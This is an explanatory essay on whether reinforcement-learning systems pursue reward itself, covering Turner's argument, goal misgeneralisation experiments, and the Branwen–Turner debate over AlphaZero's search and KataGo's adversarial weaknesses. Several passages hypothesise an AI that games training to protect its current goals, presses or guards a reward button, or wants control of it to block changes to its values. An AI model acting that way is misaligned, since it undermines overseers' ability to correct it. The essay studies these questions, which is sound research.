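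Turner supports the weaker claim by guessing that training extends existing concepts more readily than it creates new ones, much as an animal that already runs from wolves needs little experience to learn to run from bears. If the robot's network has detailed concepts of rubbish and no concept of reward, training will probably refine the concepts it has. This is plausible for the robot, but the outcome then depends on which concepts the network already has when reinforcement learning begins.

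### Selection for whatever goes with reward

Training favours policies that get more reward, so many people expect a policy that aims at reward to win in the end. Turner replies that training favours aiming at anything that coincides with reward just as strongly. In his example, the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. A policy that aims at reward, one that aims at the goal, and one that aims at red objects then all get the same return in every training episode, so training can't favour one of them on the basis of return.

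This reasoning holds only while the match is exact, and critics pointed out that it rarely is. When people rate a system's answers, the system can nearly always get slightly higher ratings by working out which answer they will rate highest than by trying to give a good answer. These small advantages might add up over a long training run.

Suppose the camera above the robot's bin misses 5 cans in every 100, all of which fall along the shaded edge. A robot that aims only to get cans into the bin earns 0.95 per can on average, while one that aims at the camera's count earns 1. Training favours the higher score, but that doesn't guarantee that the robot will pursue reward. A robot that aims to drop cans into the middle of the bin also earns 1, so a single flaw in the grader may only replace one goal that correlates with reward with another.

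This argument is weaker when there are many tasks and many graders, each with its own flaws. A system would then need many separate habits to match the score of a policy that works out what each grader rewards and does it. In the 2022 essay, Turner conceded that with a wide range of tasks, every task might reinforce thoughts about reward, while a habit specific to one task is reinforced only there. But he added that such training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do the rewarded activities.

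A small advantage in reward may also not determine which policy training produces. Penalties on large parameters, for example, can favour a policy that scores slightly less, and developers may stop training before a small difference has had much effect. Selection gives some reason to expect reward-seeking wherever reward and task diverge, but the strength of that reason depends on how large and varied the divergences are.

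### CoinRun and the cheese maze

Experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed networks learning correlates of reward much as Turner had described. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels, but could be anywhere in the test levels. In the test levels, the agents still dodged the obstacles well, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made this failure much less common.

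In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers made keys outnumber chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

Langosco and colleagues had to infer their agents' goals from behaviour alone. A year later, in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Turner and colleagues looked inside one of the networks from the same project. The network steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which in training was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby.

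Turner and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. By changing a single number in one of these channels, they could often draw the mouse towards a place they chose. They also measured how the network's activity differed with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference while the network was running. The mouse then mostly behaved as though there were no cheese. They went further than the CoinRun work by tracing a learned goal to a part of the network and showing that changes there altered the behaviour. They also found that the network had more than one goal, and that the situation affected which one it followed.

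These results are good evidence that policy-gradient training can produce a system that pursues a correlate of reward. An agent that pursued reward and knew where it came from would have stopped for the coin. But neither game offered a way to get points without the coin or the cheese, and the agents never saw their score, so the experiments could compare one correlate with another but could not compare either with the reward signal. The networks were also small and each learned from a single game, so they had no other way to find out what reward was.

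### The comparison with evolution

Turner also uses human evolution to argue that selecting for something doesn't always produce creatures that aim at it. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on copies of one's genes, including the copies carried by relatives. Yet it produced people who want food, sex and friendship rather than genetic fitness, and who use contraception.

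Human evolution is a valid counterexample, so anyone who claims that selection for reward must produce a reward optimiser has to explain why the same reasoning fails for people. It is much weaker evidence about how often selection produces a creature that aims at what it was selected for, because it is a single case and differs from training in important ways.

One difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and so couldn't aim at it, whereas a system that knows how its reward works could aim at that reward. Evolution also acts on genes over many generations, while a person learns within a lifetime from whatever the brain treats as rewarding. A policy that starts with random parameters and learns from its own episodes resembles the person at least as much as the species. It is therefore probably more useful to ask whether people pursue the rewards in their own brains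 than whether they pursue genetic fitness.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Some textbook theorems guarantee a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours.

Suppose that binning a can earns 1 and pressing a button in a distant room earns 10, that either event ends the episode, and that the discount rate is 0.9. Every entry in the table starts at 0. After the first round of updates, the square from which the robot can press the button has a value of 10. After the second round, the square before it has a value of 9, and over the next two rounds the squares before that get values of 8.1 and 7.29. After the fifth round, the square where the robot is standing has a value of about 6.6. Binning a can right away is worth only 1, so the robot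 heads for the button.

Turner gives the example of a drug on the other side of the world. If the theorem applied to people, the drug's reward would spread back through the table until everyone was travelling to take it. He argues that the theorem doesn't apply because value iteration requires knowing the reward and consequences of every action in every state. Methods that learn from experience have to try the actions to learn this, and a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

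A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that some people do travel for drugs, and some become addicts, so the conditions may hold in part. The objection exposes a real gap in the argument, because limited exploration protects the robot only from rewards it has not come across. Without the theorem, training isn't guaranteed to find the button, but it still could. If the robot sometimes presses the button during ordinary training and receives ten times the reward it gets for binning a can, policy-gradient updates will, on average, keep raising the probability of pressing rather than settle on a mix of the two actions.

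### Why an agent might leave the button alone

Turner has another reason to think that a capable system would avoid the button, even if it knew exactly what the button did. Suppose the robot wants rubbish in the bin and understands its training well enough to predict that pressing the button will make it care more about buttons and less about rubbish. Less rubbish would then end up in the bin, so its present goal gives it a reason not to press. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that a change in values would put at risk. Turner thinks this is also why most people avoid wireheading, or directly stimulating their own reward circuits, since a person who loves dogs, for example, doesn't want to become someone who cares only about the next dose.

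The argument also helps explain why exploration might stay limited. A system that understands the danger can deliberately avoid situations where what is rewarded differs from its goal, as a cautious person refuses to try heroin even once.

This argument assumes that the robot already has a goal other than reward when it learns about the button. If it bumps into the button early in training, the updates will make it press again before it has any settled goal to protect. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the system can predict the effects of pressing it, which he compares to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib. This is sensible advice, but it works only if the designers know about every such button.

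A harder problem is that protecting a goal can require seeking reward. Commenters on the essay considered a system that wants raspberries but gets more reward in training for picking blueberries. If each update strengthens the desire behind a choice, picking blueberries will teach the system to want them, so it should avoid them. If training instead keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward, a system that refuses blueberries may be discarded, so it should pick them for now to preserve its desire for raspberries. A system that reliably did this would meet Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimiser, which concerns choices alone, even though it valued reward only as a means.

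Leaving the button unpressed does not make a system safe. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. He classed this as seeking power, not reward, but the difference may matter little in practice to the person who is supposed to be holding the button.

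### Whether people pursue reward

Both sides cite people more than any other example. Turner holds that people learn their values partly from reward in the brain and end up caring about things such as friends and pets. He admits that some people care strongly about reward itself and that many care about it a little. In a footnote, he imagines a choice between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza, and guesses that most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

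That guess fits poorly with his case, because the choice is nearly the one he uses to define a reward optimiser. He responds that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's learning signal, but says he doesn't know how the two are related. Unless that relationship is known, the human example isn't reliable evidence of whether learned values outweigh reward.

Seth Herd, whose research in cognitive neuroscience dealt largely with dopamine, thinks that people do optimise reward but do it badly. He says that a person facing an important decision imagines a few striking outcomes, predicts how rewarding each would be, and roughly averages the predictions. Most people say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of the most rewarding experiences possible. Herd thinks they estimate the reward poorly because the thought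 of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures the machine would supply. He expects more capable decision-makers, human or artificial, to pursue reward more strictly.

A reply in the same discussion pointed to highly capable people who put what they value above their own reward when the two conflict. It added that someone who wants to maximise their lifetime happiness must give up pleasures now for their future self, and so must already be able to act for something other than present pleasure. That ability could equally serve a different goal.

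Herd's account is also difficult to refute, since it can explain any sacrifice as a miscalculation. One could test it by asking people whether they would enter an experience machine if their families were guaranteed never to suffer or miss them. If Herd is right, most people who refuse the usual machine should accept this one. He acknowledges that he knows of no study that directly tests whether people optimise reward. His argument is mainly about people and machines that plan, and he accepts that Turner's claim may hold for simpler systems that act from learned habit.

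### The argument that Turner withdrew

Turner once had another reason to doubt that systems would pursue reward. For reward to become a system's main goal, he thought, the system would have to start pursuing it early, before other goals took hold. But early in training, a system doesn't know that reward exists. He considered the objection that an early system might think that putting rubbish away leads to reward, and have that thought reinforced. He replied by asking why the system wouldn't think that putting rubbish away leads to blue walls, if the room happened to be blue.

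In December 2025 he withdrew this argument. It may suit a robot whose network starts with random parameters, which was the kind of system he had been picturing. But developers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, including explanations of reinforcement learning and stories about machines that want reward, and only later apply reinforcement learning. Such a model already has the concept of reward when it receives its first reward, and training can strengthen any thoughts that involve the concept. The comparison with blue walls also fails, because people have written a great deal about AI systems that pursue reward but almost nothing about ones that pursue blue walls.

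Turner's essay warned that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. With that analysis done, his account of what reinforcement strengthens still implies that a robot that knows nothing about reward will tend to learn goals such as binning rubbish, but it also describes how a model that has read about reward could come to seek it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from standard training.

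Turner's note of September 2023 also limits the case, by confining the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Critics such as Herd consider this a serious restriction because they expect the most capable systems to plan. Turner suspects that much of his reasoning carries over to planning systems, depending on how much of a system's computation comes from search while it runs. That share is large in AlphaZero, which runs hundreds of simulations before every move.

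## The case that a system which plans ahead optimises its reward

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, thinks this search is enough to make AlphaZero a system that optimises its reward. A policy network without search does what training made likely, but AlphaZero also compares the results of possible moves, and it rejects a promising capture if it finds that the capture would let its opponent checkmate it. Turner agrees that the program works this way but denies that its target is reward.

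### Where Branwen and Turner argued

One of their exchanges took place in the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, a November 2023 post about why an AI might come to care about events after its current training episode. The post's running example is an AI rewarded each day for the stamps it collects. A commenter objected that such training would produce a system that repeats whatever brought in stamps before, rather than one that works out how to get the most stamps. Branwen answered that training would favour a planner, which would do better because it can foresee that an old habit is about to stop working.

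The commenter thought that planning would outperform habits only if the planner's model is very accurate, nothing in the environment exploits the model's errors, and no easier-to-find set of habits does better with the same computing power. Branwen replied that accuracy matters little when there are few options, as in a maze where a rat can only go left or right. He added that opponents can exploit model-free systems too, and that model-free training often takes a lot of computing power. These conditions help predict whether training will produce a planner, but they matter less for AlphaZero because its programmers wrote the search.

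Branwen argued that the training method doesn't change what the system optimises either. Engineers could set AlphaZero's parameters by evolution strategies, as Martin and Sandholm later did with a variant, and the program would still search through the game for wins. He also quoted Turner as having already granted that model-based algorithms "do optimize the reward". Turner replied that the remark concerned two specific algorithms quite unlike AlphaZero. He said that *Reward is not the optimization target* had analysed only model-free methods, but that its lesson applied more widely.

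Turner conceded that a system optimises reward if most of its optimisation comes from explicit search on reward. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. He did not think AlphaZero belonged in the same category.

The argument resumed under Turner's March 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Branwen mocked the habit of treating planners as an annoying exception. Turner replied that AlphaZero learns a leaf evaluator from reward and then searches with it, which doesn't make the whole system optimise reward. He said it might instead optimise a correlate, such as winning or capturing pieces. Branwen responded that enough search corrects the network's errors, that the network is only a cache of the search, and that such programs give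 up points or pieces to make sure of a win.

### Whether enough search corrects the network

If the search tree grows until every line ends in a finished game, the rules determine every result and the network's estimates no longer matter. The search may overrate a capture at first, but it will stop favouring it once it finds the moves that follow, long before the tree is complete. Branwen concludes that AlphaZero optimises the reward directly and would play to lose if losing earned more reward.

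Researchers have proved a result of this kind for a close relative of AlphaZero's search. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), introduced a method called UCT. At each state it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + 2C · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

where C is a constant and the other symbols mean what they do in AlphaZero's search. Their theorem covers problems with one decision-maker, a fixed maximum number of steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. As the number of simulations n grows, the error in the estimated value of the root shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/n, up to a constant factor. The probability of choosing the wrong action falls towards zero.

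The proof works backwards from the last step, where every action has a fixed average payoff. The number of times UCT tries an inferior action there grows only logarithmically with the number of simulations, so inferior actions take up a shrinking share of the simulations and the overall average approaches the best payoff. One step earlier, the payoffs change as the later choices improve, but they approach fixed values, so the same reasoning applies at that step and at each earlier one back to the root. Kocsis and Szepesvári left out most of the detailed proofs for lack of space. *POLY-HOOT*, a later paper on tree search with continuous actions, builds on a newer analysis from 2019.

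The 2006 theorem doesn't apply directly to AlphaZero. Kocsis and Szepesvári stated it for one decision-maker, and chess has two players, although they did adapt UCT to two-player games for their experiments. AlphaZero also uses a different bonus, c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), which depends on a probability from the network and contains no logarithm.

A short argument suggests that the conclusion carries over. Suppose the network gives every legal move a probability above zero. While a move goes unvisited, the numerator of its bonus keeps growing and the denominator stays the same, so the search eventually tries it again. An inferior move still gets a shrinking share of the visits. If c · P is 0.5 and the move is worse than the best one by 0.5, it receives about 100 of the first 10,000 visits and about 1,000 of the first million. The average at each position therefore approaches the value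 of the best move there. Applying this backwards from finished games shows that the average at every position approaches its value under perfect play. Branwen is right about the limit, provided the game is finite and the computer has unlimited time and memory.

### What 800 simulations can reach

During training, AlphaZero stops each search after 800 simulations. That is fewer than the 900 ways for each side to play one move in a chess position where both have 30 legal moves.

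Kocsis and Szepesvári measured how quickly UCT converges in random game trees small enough to solve completely. The trees had either two moves per turn and up to 20 turns, or up to eight moves per turn and eight turns. The number of simulations UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per turn and D is the number of turns until the end. If chess followed the same rule with 30 moves per turn, UCT would need about 900 simulations four turns from the end and about 10⁵⁹ simulations 80 turns from the end, give or take a constant factor.

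Other guarantees require no less computation. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) describes AMS, a sampling method that inspired Monte Carlo tree search. The computation it requires grows as (|A|N)^H, where |A| is the number of actions, N the number of samples and H the number of steps ahead. With 30 actions, 10 samples and four steps, (|A|N)^H is 8.1 billion.

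AlphaZero needs far fewer simulations because the network steers the search towards promising moves. The network can also keep a good move out of the search. Suppose that the network gives the best move a probability of one in 10,000, while the leading move in the search has an average value of 0.2. With c held at 1.25, the bonus of the untried move reaches 0.2 only after about 2.6 million simulations. During training, the random noise at the root would often make the search try the move sooner. Without that noise, AlphaZero would not normally find it in a search of 800 simulations.

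Turner's answer to the convergence argument is strong as a description of the program that DeepMind ran, because most of that program's searches never came near the limit where the estimates stop mattering.

MuZero offers some support for this view, since it matched AlphaZero's strength without using exact game results in its search. But MuZero also differs from AlphaZero in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much strength AlphaZero would lose if its search ignored the results of finished games.

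Branwen finds it baffling that anyone would treat the network's errors as evidence of a different target, since a person who misjudges a chess position may still be trying to win. The objection is fair, but it works best for errors that have no pattern. Suppose the network consistently overrates having two bishops. In the middle of the game, where no line reaches the end, the search will repeatedly steer towards positions with two bishops. Branwen would call this a mistake about how to win, which a longer search would correct, while Turner could call it the pursuit of a correlate of winning. Both accounts predict the same moves from a search of 800 simulations and the same correction from an unlimited one.

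### The network as a cache

Branwen describes the network as "a cache or an amortization of the search algorithm". A cache stores answers so that a program doesn't have to work them out again. He argues that storing the results of earlier searches doesn't give AlphaZero a new target, just as a calculator that has stored the square root of 2 still computes square roots.

The comparison fits the network's output p better than its output v. Because p imitates the search's visit counts, it is close to a stored record of what searches found, whereas v predicts how self-play games end and does not copy a value that the search computed.

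An ordinary cache also returns exactly what the full calculation would have returned, and only for inputs that it has seen. AlphaZero's network has to judge positions that have never occurred before by generalising from similar ones. Unlike the calculator's stored root, its estimate can therefore be wrong because one position resembles another, as with the +0.8 for White's capture of the queen.

Branwen also argues that reward must be the primary target because the network's estimates derive from it. But the source of an estimate doesn't determine what the system will pursue in new situations. The robot that filled the laundry basket also got its preference for green things from reward, so the same argument would wrongly imply that reward was its primary target.

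The two cases do differ in a way that helps Branwen's argument. Because v is a forecast of the result, the search can combine it with the scores of finished games and so reduce its influence when the two conflict. The robot has no such way to correct its preferences.

Turner's distinction between reward and a learned evaluator suggests a test of the cache argument. When a programmer changes a function, the values in its cache go out of date, and a program that keeps using them is computing the old function. If someone changed how AlphaZero scores finished games, the network would still give estimates learned under the old scoring.

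### Giving up margin to secure the win

Go programs that use Monte Carlo tree search became known for giving away territory when they were ahead, if this made victory more certain, and for taking big risks when they were behind. Branwen cites this as evidence that they optimise the result of the game rather than a proxy such as territory or captured pieces, since the search passes wins and losses back up the tree but not the margin of victory.

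Suppose that a Go program is ahead and has two candidate moves:

- A safe move wins by 1 point with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise loses by 1.
- An ambitious move wins by 20 points with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise loses by 5.

The ambitious move has a higher expected margin than the safe move, 15 points against 0.9. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the safe move has the higher expected result, 0.9 against 0.6. A program that counts only wins and losses will therefore play the safe move, though human spectators may find it timid.

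*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for the other half of the pattern. When losing, a player who wants the best chance of winning should prefer moves that make the final score more variable. Losing by 30 points is no worse for that player than losing by 2, so a gamble is worth taking if it raises the chance of winning even slightly.

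Designers who want a program's play to depend on the margin of victory have to include the margin in its reward. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) treats this as a burden of AlphaZero's method, because users must decide how much a large margin is worth compared with a win. The paper proposes a version that needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes. The need to make this choice so carefully suggests that AlphaZero's play follows the chosen reward fairly closely.

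The margin argument is good evidence that AlphaZero's main target was not capturing pieces or gaining territory. It is weaker evidence that the target was reward, since Turner also listed winning among the correlates. In AlphaZero's training, a win and a reward of 1 always occurred together, so a program would give up margin whether it pursued winning or reward.

Policy-gradient training on wins and losses would also favour the safe move, even in a network that never looks ahead, because that move wins more often. Choosing a safer move over a larger winning margin therefore fits Turner's account of model-free systems as well as it fits Branwen's account of planners.

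### Reversing the score of a finished game

An engineer could separate the trained network's habits from the score used in the search by leaving the network unchanged and reversing how the search scores finished games. A player who gives checkmate would then get −1, and the player who is checkmated would get 1.

With the score reversed, White takes the queen in the earlier example, even though this allows checkmate. This is weak evidence about what the search optimises, because the network already rated the capture highest before the search began.

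Black's reply is a better test, because here the network and the reversed score favour different moves. Suppose Black can either give checkmate, which the network gives a probability of 0.7, or move the king, which it gives 0.3. After the king move, Black is a queen behind, and the network estimates Black's result as −0.8 in every position the search reaches from there. The constant c is 1.25, as before.

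The search tries the checkmate first and gets −1, then tries the king move and gets −0.8. Before the third simulation, the scores of the two moves are:

- checkmate: −1 + 1.25 × 0.7 × √2 / 2 = −0.38
- king move: −0.8 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √2 / 2 = −0.53

The search goes back to the checkmate, although its result was worse, because the network rates the move so highly. The balance shifts as the bonuses shrink:

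| Simulations | Visits to the checkmate | Visits to the king move | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | Checkmate |
| 100 | About 33 | About 67 | King move |
| 800 | About 114 | About 686 | King move |

The king move takes a lasting lead after about 26 simulations. With ordinary scoring, the program would give checkmate however long it searched.

The results of the longer searches support Branwen's view. The program stopped playing a move to which its network gives a high probability, without any retraining, because the score used in the search changed. Without search, the policy network would keep giving checkmate. The longer the program searches, the more closely its choice follows the new score, as the convergence argument predicts.

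Turner can point to the search of 10 simulations, in which the trained habit outweighs the score. He can also point out that the figure of −0.8 comes from a network trained on ordinary chess, in which being a queen behind usually leads to defeat. Under the reversed score, each player wants to lose, so the estimate may well have the wrong sign. Even with 800 simulations, the search avoids the checkmate by comparing the new score with an estimate learned under the old one.

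The same mixture would affect whole games. In the opening, the search seldom reaches a finished game, so the altered program would play nearly the same strong moves as the original. Near the end, it would start to avoid giving checkmate. AlphaZero would therefore fall between a system that fully optimised the new score, which would try to lose from the first move, and one that only followed its trained habits, which would try to win until the last. With more computing power, it would come closer to fully optimising the new score.

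### Choosing the best of several answers

Some systems search on reward much more directly than AlphaZero does. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same request. A reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer, scores each one. A short program then returns the answer with the highest score.

If the reward model scores four answers 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the user sees the second. If the reward model ranked everything the language model would write, the chance that at least one of n independent answers came from the top tenth would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 10 per cent for one answer and about 81 per cent for 16.

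If the reward model's scores were reversed, the program would immediately return a different one of the same four answers, the one that had scored 0.2. No network would need retraining, and the search wouldn't have to reach the end of a long line of play, because every candidate is scored before the program chooses. The search covers only a few candidates, but it ranks all of them by the reward model's score.

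Developers can use the same reward model to train the language model with a policy-gradient method. The trained model then writes highly rated answers without using the reward model. If the developers reversed the reward model's scores after training, the language model would still write the same answers. The two systems may produce equally good answers while responding differently to a change in reward.

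Best-of-n fits Turner's concession about explicit search on reward, and Branwen would presumably agree. But that concession implies little about wanting, because the combined procedure can select a high-scoring answer even if neither the language model nor the reward model aims at a high score. The procedure also can't tamper with the reward model, because it can only choose among the answers.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

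Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, introduced a distinction that helps to describe all of these systems. A direct optimiser searches for the best solution to the current problem by comparing options against a particular loss or reward function. An amortised optimiser has learned a mapping from problems to solutions, so it can produce an answer without comparing options. Millidge borrowed the terms from statistics, and "amortised" here means that the computation used in training is spread over many later uses.

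A courier in a new city might compare several routes on a map before each delivery, which is direct optimisation. After a few years, the courier drives from habit. If the city closes a bridge, a courier who checks an up-to-date map will avoid it, but one who relies on habit may still drive to it.

AlphaZero combines the direct choice of best-of-n sampling with the amortised rule of a policy network trained by REINFORCE. Its search compares moves directly but relies on the network's amortised suggestions and estimates.

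In the opening, AlphaZero's search is almost entirely direct optimisation of an amortised estimate, but close to checkmate it is largely direct optimisation of the result under the rules. Turner and Branwen can both accept this description, which leaves open how well the estimate predicts winning.

### What is about words and what is about facts

Much of the disagreement concerns the phrase "optimises its reward". Branwen applies it to a system that gets closer to the choices with the highest reward as it searches more. Turner applies it to a system in which most of the optimisation comes from search on reward itself. AlphaZero meets Branwen's standard in the limit, but it fails Turner's for most of a real game. Turner himself suggested that he and Branwen might be using the phrase differently.

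People who make this case also use "reward" loosely. Branwen calls the score of a finished game in the search a reward because the same rules produce the result used in training. If "reward" means only the number that changes the system in training, AlphaZero's search cannot be optimising reward during a match. The choice of definition doesn't affect predictions about which move the program will play.

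Turner's standard is also hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a system's optimisation comes from each part. Best-of-16 sampling picks the answer with the highest reward out of 16, but the language model has already ruled out nearly all possible strings of words, so even here someone could credit the model with most of the optimisation. The same uncertainty affects the claim that AlphaZero's strength comes mostly from its estimates.

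Other parts of the disagreement are about how AlphaZero behaves, and experiments can settle them. One could measure how much weaker the program becomes when its search doesn't use the exact results of finished games, or how often a search a thousand times longer corrects a bad move. One could also check whether the network's errors follow a pattern. If they are scattered, averaging over a large tree will remove many of them, and the program will play much as though it aimed at winning. But if the network consistently overrates some feature of a position, the search will favour moves that lead to it in game after game, until the end is close enough for the search to reach finished games, which the rules score exactly.

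## What AlphaZero-like programs turn out to pursue

Researchers have tested whether the network's errors follow a pattern and whether search removes them, mostly without this dispute in mind. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, so most experiments use open-source programs of the same design: KataGo and Leela Zero, which play Go, and Leela Chess Zero, called Leela below.

### The network without its search

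*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated the strength of KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, with and without search. Without search, playing straight from its policy network, KataGo was about as good as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 search simulations per move, it was much stronger than any human.

Later networks needed less search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 simulations per move for a KataGo network from December 2023. They also trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of network. It was weaker than KataGo at the same amount of search and needed 32,768 simulations to reach the level of top human players. With enough search, a weaker network can therefore play about as well as a stronger one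 that searches less.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) had the policy network of the chess program Leela play on Lichess without any search. It played at the level of a strong amateur, with a rating between 2,099 and 2,306 depending on the speed of the games. The full program, which uses search, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network.

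Turner thinks the reach of his argument depends on how much of a program's computation comes from search, which these figures don't measure. The network takes a program from random play to expert play, and search takes it from there to superhuman play. But the network learned by imitating earlier searches, so part of its unaided strength comes from search too. A program's strength also doesn't show what it pursues, since it can win often by pursuing either winning or something that usually leads to winning.

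### Look-ahead inside the network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) presents evidence that Leela's policy network looks ahead even without search, rather than playing by pattern recognition alone. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles that the network solves and made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing a piece, so that the network's answer changed. They then replaced the network's internal activity for one square of the original position with its activity for the same square of the copy.

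This made little difference for most squares, but it sharply lowered the probability of the right move when the square was the destination of the player's following move. The network was using information about that later move to choose the present one.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the method to longer sequences and found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move, counting both players' moves, and weak signs to the seventh. In positions with two promising lines of play, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network compares alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

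Training a network to imitate a search can therefore produce one that does a little searching itself. This makes the distinction between planners and policy networks less sharp than the usual examples suggest, and much of the dispute depends on that distinction. However, these experiments do not establish what the look-ahead is for, because a network that looked ahead to win pieces would show similar activity in many of the same puzzles.

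Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's output does not always follow its look-ahead. They applied the final stage of the network, which turns internal activity into move probabilities, to each of the earlier layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move the highest probability, but the final output ranked a different move first. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and, using the same selection rules, 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

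About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. To describe the pattern, Sandmann and colleagues used measures from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues had used these measures in 2022 to look for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

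Safe play usually goes with winning, so it is a good example of a learned correlate of reward. It can even outweigh a forced checkmate, which is how 46 per cent of the forgotten puzzles ended. The result fits Turner's account well, at least for the policy network.

The full program behaves differently. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search, with its original settings, on the forgotten puzzles. The winning move received 93 per cent of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. A program that pursued safety for its own sake would not have switched so readily to a sacrifice. These results are some of the best evidence for Branwen's view that search overrides the network's habits.

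The puzzles suit search, though, because each has one clearly winning line of a few moves. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output, v, was also higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move that its policy output, p, wrongly favoured. The search therefore had a reliable evaluation and needed only to try the right move.

### When the leaf evaluator is wrong

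Wang and colleagues found positions in which KataGo's value estimates were badly wrong. They trained an attacking program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network while planning, but in the game it could only place stones or pass. It did not become good at Go and still loses to human amateurs.

Their first attack exploited the policy network's tendency to pass too early. KataGo without search could be led to pass while behind on points, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games. Against KataGo with eight simulations, the attacker won 88 per cent of games if it simulated KataGo's search in full, but only 15 per cent with its ordinary method, which uses less compute. Search is well suited to correcting this error, because the game is over two moves after the mistake begins and the true result can then be calculated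 from the rules.

Wang and colleagues blocked early passing with a handwritten rule and retrained the attacker. The second attack leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

Extra search helped much less this time. Wang and colleagues ran the tests below on the 2022 and 2023 networks, and Tseng and colleagues ran the rest.

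| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
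| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The results for 1 million and 10 million simulations come from 50 games each, and the 17.5 per cent figure comes from 40, so these figures are rough.

With the 2022 network, the program makes the mistake less often as it searches more, as Branwen's argument predicts. But increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 simulations to 10 million, only reduced the attacker's win rate from 97 to 72 per cent. At 10 million simulations, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. So for this kind of position, Turner is right that the learned evaluation governs play at any search budget people use.

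A replica of AlphaZero shares KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained a similar attacker against the replica. The attacker won 90 per cent of games against the network alone and 65 per cent when the network used a search of 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The 2023 and 2024 networks trained this way resisted the original attacker, but newly trained attackers still beat them with larger or differently shaped rings. Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train, with the same outcome. They built the vision transformer to test whether the usual type of network caused the weakness, but it had the weakness too. They now suspect self-play, because a program that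 plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how such rings get captured.

Some attacks do become much less effective when the defender searches more. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained won 81 per cent of games against a defender with 512 simulations but only 4 per cent against the same defender with 4,096. How much search it takes to correct an error seems to depend on how far ahead the program must look before its network evaluates the position correctly.

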